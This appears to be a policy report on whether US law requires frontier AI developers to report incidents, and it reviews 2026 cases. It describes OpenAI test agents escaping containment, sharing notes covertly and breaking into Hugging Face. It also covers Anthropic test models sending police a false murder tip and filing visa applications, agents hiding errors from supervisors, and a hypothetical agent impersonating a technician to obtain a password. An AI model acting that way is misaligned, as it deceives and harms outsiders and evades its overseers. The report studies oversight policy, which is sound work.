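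The framework does not seem to have filled the gap in reporting. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) found that the framework had no public standard for reporting incidents, and that people in the industry still didn't know exactly which models were covered, who would review their models, or how to approach the government. A White House official replied that work with the industry on implementation was continuing. The private text may contain reporting terms for participants, but a company that has never seen the text can't follow them, and a victim can't check whether a developer did.

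The order has no provision on reporting AI incidents. The closest thing is a clearinghouse, which the Treasury was to set up with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. If Larkfield's model discovered a flaw in a hospital router, the company could sensibly report it there. The clearinghouse might well get the router fixed even if the model had already used the flaw to break into the hospital's network, but nobody there would be responsible for finding out why the model did it.

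The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, was still asking the government to publish criteria for trusted partners. That suggests the secrecy continued into October.

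The order does not name CAISI, and Nolan reported that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews. CAISI's evaluators may be among them, since they have more experience with unreleased models than almost anyone else in the government. CAISI also keeps its own agreements, which cover subjects the order leaves out, such as chemical and biological weapons. But a developer now has several offices to choose from, which is awkward for a scheduled test and would be worse in an emergency.

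### The September accord

The third arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. It has a smaller role for the government and leaves companies to supervise themselves. Trump published it on September 29, 2026, with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

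The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after the companies met with the Super Intelligence Force. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

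These are sensible measures that could improve incident reports. A monitoring team makes Larkfield more likely to notice incidents, and an auditor might find an episode that an engineer had quietly closed. But the monitoring team, the auditor and the board committee all work for the company, and none of the dated commitments involves telling a public body what they find. ABC News reported in November that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration had not said how it would monitor the results. With the new dates, outsiders can at least ask in January whether each company has hired its auditor.

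The three arrangements have different members, which would complicate any attempt to build a reporting system on them. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither has an announced agreement with CAISI. A company that releases open models may be outside the framework altogether. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are in both the accord and the CAISI program, so a reporting clause added to either would reach those four but miss much of the rest of the industry.

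### What voluntary testing is good for

No federal law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, with or without safeguards, but CAISI has received both by asking. Anyone who argues for replacing voluntary testing with something stricter has to account for this, because a company under compulsion might deliver only what the law specified. Anthropic gave its evaluators internal documentation and several configurations of the same system, and it's hard to imagine a statute listing all of these in advance.

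Voluntary arrangements are also quick. The agencies designed the framework in two months, and NIST says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting rule was still not in force in November 2026. An AI law that took that long would describe models that nobody used any more. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the White House makes a broader version of this argument, contrasting Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it regards as Biden's top-down approach.

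It is debatable how voluntary this testing is. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. In the following weeks OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes these events. OpenAI and Google had almost certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described this sort of federal influence as operating outside formal rulemaking, with few published standards to guide companies.

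That has drawn criticism from both sides. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in a comment quoted by Nolan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected similarly to "secret, voluntary rules". Thierer would presumably like less oversight and the other two more, but all three object to discretion that outsiders cannot inspect. Their complaint applies less to CAISI's agreements, whose general purpose, at least, is public.

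Another worry is that the tests look for the wrong things. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that the framework, judging by the leaks, leaves out many core AI safety concerns. This seems right about the order, because its benchmarks measure how well a model can hack. A test of skill alone won't reveal whether an agent will hack without being asked.

The most specific criticism comes from a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Mingyan Liu. Under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed a type of attack at which a new model excels, the NSA would find the model below the threshold and have no reason to look again. The developer might know about the capability but would have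 little incentive to disclose it.

Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on funding from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Liu concedes that using another assessor would add delay and expense.

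The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is somewhat less so. The laboratories would be independent of the developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already pays for much of their work. They would probably catch technical errors, but are less certain to resist a decision that the department badly wanted. The part about NIST is easier to support because NIST is good at publishing criteria, and it would give the civilian side of the government a small but definite role.

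None of these proposals would bring in incident reports, and the success of voluntary testing is weaker evidence than it may seem that voluntary reporting would work. A developer that shows CAISI a model before launch gets free help from skilled evaluators and can fix the problems they find before customers or journalists hear of them. A developer that tells CAISI about a break-in gets much less in return. The damage has already happened, the victim may sue, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also normally administers export controls. After June 2026, a company's lawyers would probably consider that before the company reported an incident.

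## Does federal law require AI developers to report incidents to anyone?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or rule imposes a general duty on frontier developers to tell a public body when one of their models misbehaves. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer of September 16 (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour exposes data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under the rules of a particular industry. The White House called for disclosure in October, and members of Congress have introduced bills to change the law, but Congress hasn't passed any of them.

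The exceptions cover many kinds of incidents. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, and there are others for crashes and faulty products. Lawmakers and agencies wrote almost all of them without AI developers in mind, but an AI incident can still fall under one because of the industry it happens in or the damage it does.

### Five duties that catch some AI incidents

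| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | An AI incident it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical infrastructure sector, or a ransom payment by one | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | An agent tries a stolen password, and the login fails |
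| Securities disclosure | A cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material to its investors | Four business days after that judgment | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing | A giant company's agent breaks into a small charity's server |
| Defense contracts | A cyber incident affecting protected defense information, the systems that hold it, or critical support for the military | 72 hours after discovery | The Defense Department | An agent escapes from a contractor's separate commercial test network |
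| Vehicle crashes | A crash in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on at some point in the previous 30 seconds | Five days for serious crashes | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | A self-driving car runs a red light and hits nothing |
| Medical devices | A device may have caused a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers; five working days if the public needs urgent protection | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | An office agent cancels forty hospital appointments |

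The SEC's rule exists to protect shareholders. According to Merken and Scarcella, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, but it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule concerns the company's own systems and data. If a Google or Microsoft agent wrecked a charity's server, the charity might close, but the damage would hardly affect the company's shareholders. A privately held developer doesn't have to file.

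The defense duty comes from a contract clause for companies that handle sensitive military information. It covers about 72,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). A frontier developer that sells to the Defense Department may well be one of them, but the clause protects only particular information and the systems around it, so the developer doesn't have to report an accident elsewhere in the company under it. Civilian contractors will soon have a similar duty. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that forthcoming rules will give them 72 hours to report breaches involving "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not secret. The rules will cover more AI companies but won't change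 what they have to report.

The crash rule is the closest thing the federal government has to a working AI incident rule. The highway safety agency introduced it by order in 2021 and relaxed some of its terms in 2025. A manufacturer has to report a qualifying crash if the system was on, whether or not the system was to blame. This trigger is sensible because nobody knows the cause in the first few days, but it doesn't cover incidents without a crash.

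Of the five, only the medical device rule clearly covers near-misses, because it includes malfunctions that hurt nobody but could well hurt someone next time. But it applies only to devices, and in 2016 Congress excluded software for the administrative support of health facilities from the definition of a device, naming appointment schedules as an example. So the FDA's rule does not apply if the agent from Larkfield, the invented company, cancels forty appointments, even if some of the patients urgently needed to see a doctor.

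Privacy law covers some other incidents. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and that federal statutes add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. An agent that copied patients' records would probably trigger several of these requirements. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a developer that lies about its safeguards, and the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. But these powers let an agency act once it has learned of an incident, and neither requires a developer to report one.

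### Whom CIRCIA covers

CIRCIA will impose by far the broadest of these duties. Congress passed it in 2022 after two cyberattacks showed how little the government knew about such attacks. In one, hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. In the other, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Before CIRCIA, the government had relied on voluntary cooperation, according to SC Media.

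CIRCIA also requires a center inside CISA to receive, combine and analyze the reports, under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. CISA must make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and agencies that receive cyber reports under other rules must share them with CISA. Congress has written no similar requirements for AI incidents.

The duty applies to "covered entities" in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which CISA defines in its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). A company in one of these sectors is covered if it is too big to count as a small business, or if it meets any one of a list of other criteria, regardless of size. CISA interprets "in a sector" broadly, so the food sector includes restaurants and the health sector includes funeral homes. Poireault quotes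 an industry estimate that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply.

Large frontier developers are probably among them. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and these companies are far above the small-business limit. A developer of any size would also meet a criterion if it knowingly supplied software or services to the federal government. But the sector's criteria don't mention AI developers, so their inclusion is an inference. CISA uses plans from around 2015 to help decide who belongs to a sector, and those plans were written years before anyone sold a general-purpose model. The final rule could also be narrower than the proposal.

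### What a covered developer would have to report

CIRCIA requires a report only from the organization that "experiences" the incident, so coverage matters less than it seems. Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, a summary for the Congressional Research Service, describes the businesses that report as the victims of cyberattacks. When Larkfield's agent broke into the firm that makes control software for waterworks, CIRCIA would have required a report from that firm but not from Larkfield.

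In a similar case, CISA's proposal would not require a cloud or software provider to report an incident just because it harmed the provider's customers. The provider would have to report only if it suffered a substantial incident itself, which could include harm to customers that seriously disrupted its own business. This makes sense for ordinary hacking, where the provider is usually a victim too and the attacker won't report. When an AI agent carries out the attack, the company behind the agent is a known business with the staff to file a report, but CIRCIA does not require it to.

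The next condition is actual harm. Congress excluded events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a computer system or its data. The proposed rule requires at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a disruption of the organization's ability to do business;
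- unauthorized access that came through a supplier, such as a cloud company.

CISA said that blocked phishing messages and failed attempts to gain access would typically not qualify. It acknowledged good policy reasons for requiring reports of potential harm, as some other federal rules do, but concluded that Congress's wording did not allow it. CIRCIA therefore does not cover the agent that tries a stolen password a day after the hospital changed it.

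CIRCIA works well for an AI incident that looks like a successful cyberattack. CISA proposed to judge incidents by their effect rather than the technique used, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI agent did the hacking. A victim that doesn't know the cause must still report the incident if it reasonably believes that someone acted without lawful authority.

The hardest cases are those in which an agent doesn't break into anything but does something its operator never wanted. A cyber incident under CIRCIA has to happen "without lawful authority". Suppose a hospital gives Larkfield's agent full access to the surgery calendar and asks it to remove duplicates, and the agent deletes all of March. The disruption could easily be serious enough to qualify, but the agent may not have acted "without lawful authority", because the hospital gave it access and asked it to edit the calendar.

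In CISA's nearest example, a contractor doing what the contract requires misconfigures a device and causes an outage. That is not reportable, because Congress excluded incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner. The agent's mistake looks much like the contractor's. The hospital's lawyers could answer that the agent was told to remove duplicates and had no authority to delete March, which is also a reasonable reading. CISA's examples involve human contractors and attackers, and don't show how far an agent's authority extends.

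The same exclusion could complicate the reporting of incidents that begin in tests. It covers an authorized penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, even if the test accidentally disables services that other companies depend on. Anthropic reported this year that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A developer in such a case might argue that the exclusion applies because it requested the test and owned the system where the test started. I would not expect that argument to succeed when an agent enters someone else's computer, because the computer's owner did not request the test.

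If a covered company fails to report, the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting* lets CISA ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, which the government can enforce in court. Poireault adds that CIRCIA shields reports from public-records requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions, but does not shield the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. As written, CIRCIA has all six elements of a reporting rule, including protection for the reporter and a consequence for failing to report.

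### Why the rule is late

None of this binds private companies yet, because the statute lets CISA set the starting dates in its final rule. Mascellino noted in November that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily.

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It then missed a May 2026 target and the September target that replaced it. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10.

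The rule's breadth seems to be the main cause of the delay. Many commenters on the proposal wanted CISA to cover fewer companies, demand less paperwork and fit the rule to existing reporting requirements. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, then disrupted the schedule. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit with other reporting requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

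The White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so this one could appear soon. Because the government has not released the draft, outsiders can't tell whether CISA has changed the criteria that would cover frontier developers or the definition of a reportable incident.

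### The 2023 demand for safety test results

The federal government has once required companies to hand over information specifically because they were frontier AI developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order did so under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The act lets the president collect information from companies about the country's industrial base, and those that willfully refuse face criminal penalties.

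Biden directed the Commerce Department to use that power on companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. As an interim threshold, the order used 10^26 computing operations in training, which was more than any developer was known to have used at the time. These companies had to tell the government about:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
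- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things.

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them. The administration was beginning to apply the requirement in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release. Developers did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, which NIST was supposed to develop. That September, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports.

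This rule required companies to report when they trained a large model, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A company whose older, smaller model broke into a hospital's computers did not have to report it. Reports were also due only quarterly, so if Larkfield had filed its test results on a Monday and lost control of an agent on Tuesday, it would have had no new deadline until the following quarter. Officials might have learned from the test results that the model was good at hacking, but not that it had hacked something.

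The requirement lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce bureau had issued its final rule. Only the voluntary testing that CAISI now runs remained.

The episode suggests that a president might be able to make developers report incidents without a new law. Biden used a power that Congress had already given the president for another purpose. A later president could try to demand incident reports in the same way, as long as Congress keeps renewing that power. But critics objected in 2023 that Congress had meant the Act for defense production, and a demand for reports about failures in office software would invite the same objection. The requirement would also last only as long as the president wanted it to.

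### The state deadlines

Two large states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses imminent danger, they must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

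New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers it covers must then report incidents within 72 hours to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. A frontier developer that discovers a serious incident this month therefore faces a state reporting deadline in California but not yet in New York.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test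 designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's final text follows California's closely.

### One incident under all of these rules

Suppose Larkfield is testing an unreleased agent on a copy of a hospital router. The test network is supposed to be closed, but an engineer has left outgoing email switched on. The agent emails the router manufacturer's support desk eleven times, pretending to be a hospital technician and asking for the maintenance password. The support staff find the messages odd and ignore them. Two days later, a Larkfield engineer discovers the emails in the logs.

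The agent acted outside what its operator authorized, which makes this an AI incident. It is also alarming, because the agent lied to strangers to get a password. But the agent breached no system, so hardly any of the reporting duties apply.

CIRCIA would not apply even if the final rule were in force, because the manufacturer received some messages but lost nothing, like a company that blocks a phishing attempt. The SEC's rule does not apply either, even if Larkfield is a public company, because Larkfield's own systems and data are intact. The defense clause applies only if the test network held protected military information. The reporting rules for car crashes and medical devices do not apply because the incident involved neither.

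California's law comes a little closer to covering this incident because it mentions deception, but it is about models that deceive their own developer, and this agent deceived the manufacturer's staff. Nobody was hurt, and eleven unanswered emails are weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. Larkfield probably would not have to report the incident in California now or in New York next month.

Larkfield could still report the incident voluntarily. CISA accepts voluntary reports, the October guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA advises developers to notify the government, and CAISI's evaluators would probably like to know before they next test the model. But a company worried about its reputation could fix the email setting and tell no one without breaking any reporting law that applies to it.

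Now suppose a new employee on the support desk answers the fourth message and sends the password. The agent uses it to enter the manufacturer's network and copies a large file of customer records. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, the manufacturer would very likely have to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing the break-in had happened. If the file contained the kinds of personal information covered by state notification laws, the manufacturer would have to notify the customers. If it were a public company and judged the theft to be material, it would also have to tell investors.

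Larkfield's position under CIRCIA would be much the same as before, because the break-in happened to the manufacturer. But Larkfield has the logs and knows which model was responsible and whether other copies are running. The manufacturer's report to CISA must include any identifying information it has about the attacker, but it has only the name of a made-up hospital technician.

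## Who was told when AI systems went wrong in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported their 2026 incidents to many recipients, including the companies their agents had broken into, a police department, the State Department and the White House. The public record doesn't show that either company told CAISI about any of the incidents. For incidents with exact dates, most of the reporting delay came before the developer noticed the incident, or at least before it understood what it was seeing.

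The table gives the main dates for five cases. A dash marks a date that is unclear.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19 | July 20 | FBI, before OpenAI noticed; White House science adviser, in July | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | — | September | September | — |
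| Anthropic test model files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 8 to the State Department; October 9 to the White House | October 9 |
| Anthropic test model sends police a false murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 7 to the police; by October 9 to the White House | October 9 |
| Anthropic models break into three companies | April–July | After July 21 | — | — | Summer |

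### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got stuck on very hard tasks, exchanged notes through an unintended channel, and looked for the answers on the internet. They got out of the test environment on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied private data.

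Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, according to the company's July 16 public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't name the agencies.

OpenAI learned of the attack from that notice. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own research network set off an investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced its part in it on July 21.

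Other accounts give slightly different dates. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, wrote that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI's account is more detailed and more plausible. OpenAI says 11 days passed between the escape and the alert, and it credits the discovery to evidence from both companies.

It is less clear how the US government found out. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI. The notification probably came from Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. When The National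 (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the National Cyber Director's office had replied by publication.

These recipients could do very different things with the news. Hugging Face could cancel passwords and secure its servers, and had started doing so before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI could investigate a crime, but nobody seems to have connected the attack to OpenAI until July 20. Kratsios could advise the president. The EU's AI Office had the clearest legal role, which it used to open its investigation of OpenAI.

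A national recipient might have helped even before OpenAI noticed anything, by asking every frontier developer to check for a match with Hugging Face's evidence. The agents were still active inside OpenAI's network until July 19, so a warning even two or three days earlier would have been useful. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact on July 17 and missed the connection, so a phone call would not have been enough unless someone also compared the technical evidence from both sides.

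### A public inbox in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, between 63 and 121 days later depending on the exact dates. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because the portal belonged to the government, one message notified both the victim and the state.

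OpenAI sent that message to the general public inbox Fischer and Presta described. Whoever reads such an inbox can forward an email but probably can't take a portal offline or reach OpenAI's engineers by phone.

It is unclear when OpenAI discovered this breach. The company searched its old test records after the Hugging Face attack and may have found the Medicare case then, in which case late detection would explain most of the delay. It would be much worse if OpenAI staff knew in June and waited all summer to tell a government that its system had been breached. A rule requiring companies to report the date of discovery would at least show which of these happened.

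### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's best-documented cases involved no break-in. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone matching the description in the area. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms.

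The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, shut down the test process and told the police on October 7. Anthropic and the police met the next day. The police department called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

The visa applications went through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic informed the department on October 8. A department official said the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

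On October 9, Anthropic gave details of these and other incidents to the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which responded in a statement that reporting was "not optional". Anthropic had now contacted three public bodies on three consecutive days. It had more to contact, because its report listed the White House and other government agencies among the affected organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

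The police could discard the tip and the State Department could discard the applications, but neither could find out what else the same tests had done. The Force was told last, and only because Anthropic volunteered the information. It heard about incidents at several organizations at once, and told Anthropic to be open with the victims and the public and to remedy any harm.

Anthropic published its report late that evening. The report described the false tip and grouped the other incidents into categories, such as submitting forms and getting around requirements to pay, but didn't go into detail about the government agencies. The public learned the number of visa applications from the State Department official. Anthropic said the newly disclosed incidents had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for these two. It also switched off internet access for Claude in all internal tests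 until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### Three break-ins that nobody noticed

The first case led to the discovery of the fifth. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude models had broken into three companies. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins to between April and July. Even if the first break-in happened on the last day of April, it went unnoticed for almost 12 weeks.

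A much larger search later brought the count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the test told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the test connected. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. The companies remain unnamed, and it is unclear which public bodies Anthropic told and when.

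OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, as a warning from a good recipient of incident reports would have. But Anthropic's first review covered only cybersecurity tests. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was doing a different kind of test, and Anthropic didn't find that incident for about another two months.

### How much of the delay could a rule remove?

The next table splits each delay into the time before and after the developer noticed the incident. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay, counting "late September" as September 21 to 30.

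| Case | Event to detection | Detection to first notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from the break-in on July 11 | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | 63–121 days |
| Visa application in May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 130–160 days |
| Visa applications in August | 21–60 days | 8–17 days | 38–68 days |
| False murder tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

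The false tip is the clearest example, because almost 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. If the company had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by October 1 instead of October 7, about a tip that was already 75 days old. The visa applications would have reached the State Department between 5 and 14 days sooner. These gains are modest, but they would have mattered more if a detective had been following up the tip, or if an agent had left something harmful running on somebody's server.

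In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour deadline starting on July 19 would have saved no time, because OpenAI took only a day. Better monitoring would have helped far more. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

But July 19 was not the first time that OpenAI's staff had seen something wrong. The technical report lists several earlier signs:

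- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
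- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Whether a reporting rule could have helped depends on which events it covers. A rule limited to harm to outsiders would not have applied to any of these events, at least as OpenAI understood them then. The broader definition in the October guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA would have covered what OpenAI discovered on July 5. If that definition had been binding in July, with a 72-hour deadline, the company would have had to report by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

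It is hard to say what a recipient would have done with three days. An experienced analyst might have asked why the tests were running again and whether the agents could still communicate, or might have filed the report without acting on it. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet grasp the significance of the message board, so they couldn't have explained it to the government. Still, this is the strongest case in the 2026 record for requiring reports of near-misses and internal failures, because the delay that mattered came after people had seen the evidence.

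### What the developers built for themselves

In May 2026, before any of this became public, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders. California's law uses the same narrow term. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, concluded that the state reporting laws arguably didn't cover even the Hugging Face breach.

A more useful disclosure framework followed bad publicity. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI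 to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode fits neither category well.

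OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It added that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. On September 16 it published six new cases along with its framework for reporting misalignment, which occurs when a model's goals or actions depart from what people intended. In some of the cases, Wheatley writes, agents invented data, hid errors from their human supervisors or put files on the open internet without asking. All six happened within the previous six months, while the systems were still in development.

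By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few other industries volunteer this much about their failures, and several of the cases would not have been reportable under any law. Many were months old when they were published.

The company is also changing its internal procedures. In its technical report, it promises a severity scale that determines when staff must escalate an agent's behaviour, including attempts to get around controls and unauthorized cooperation between agents. It also promises to settle who may stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties. The plan addresses what went wrong on June 27, when on-call staff let the test continue, but it does not mention telling a government.

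Anthropic said in its September account of the break-ins that it was also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If both companies stick with their criteria, outsiders will be able to notice when a report is late. But each company chooses its own criteria and can change them.

### What outsiders still can't see

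Voluntary disclosure is good evidence that a kind of failure exists. OpenAI's reports show that agents will sometimes break into a stranger's system to finish a test. They also explain how such incidents develop, often in unflattering detail. For example, OpenAI chose to disclose that its own staff had let the June test continue.

Published cases are very weak evidence of how common the failures are. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, publishes 19 cases this year and its main rival publishes none. The rival may have better-behaved agents, or it may never have searched its records. If Larkfield publishes 40 cases next year, its agents may have become worse, or its monitoring may have improved. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many tests each company ran, how it searched them and what it chose to omit.

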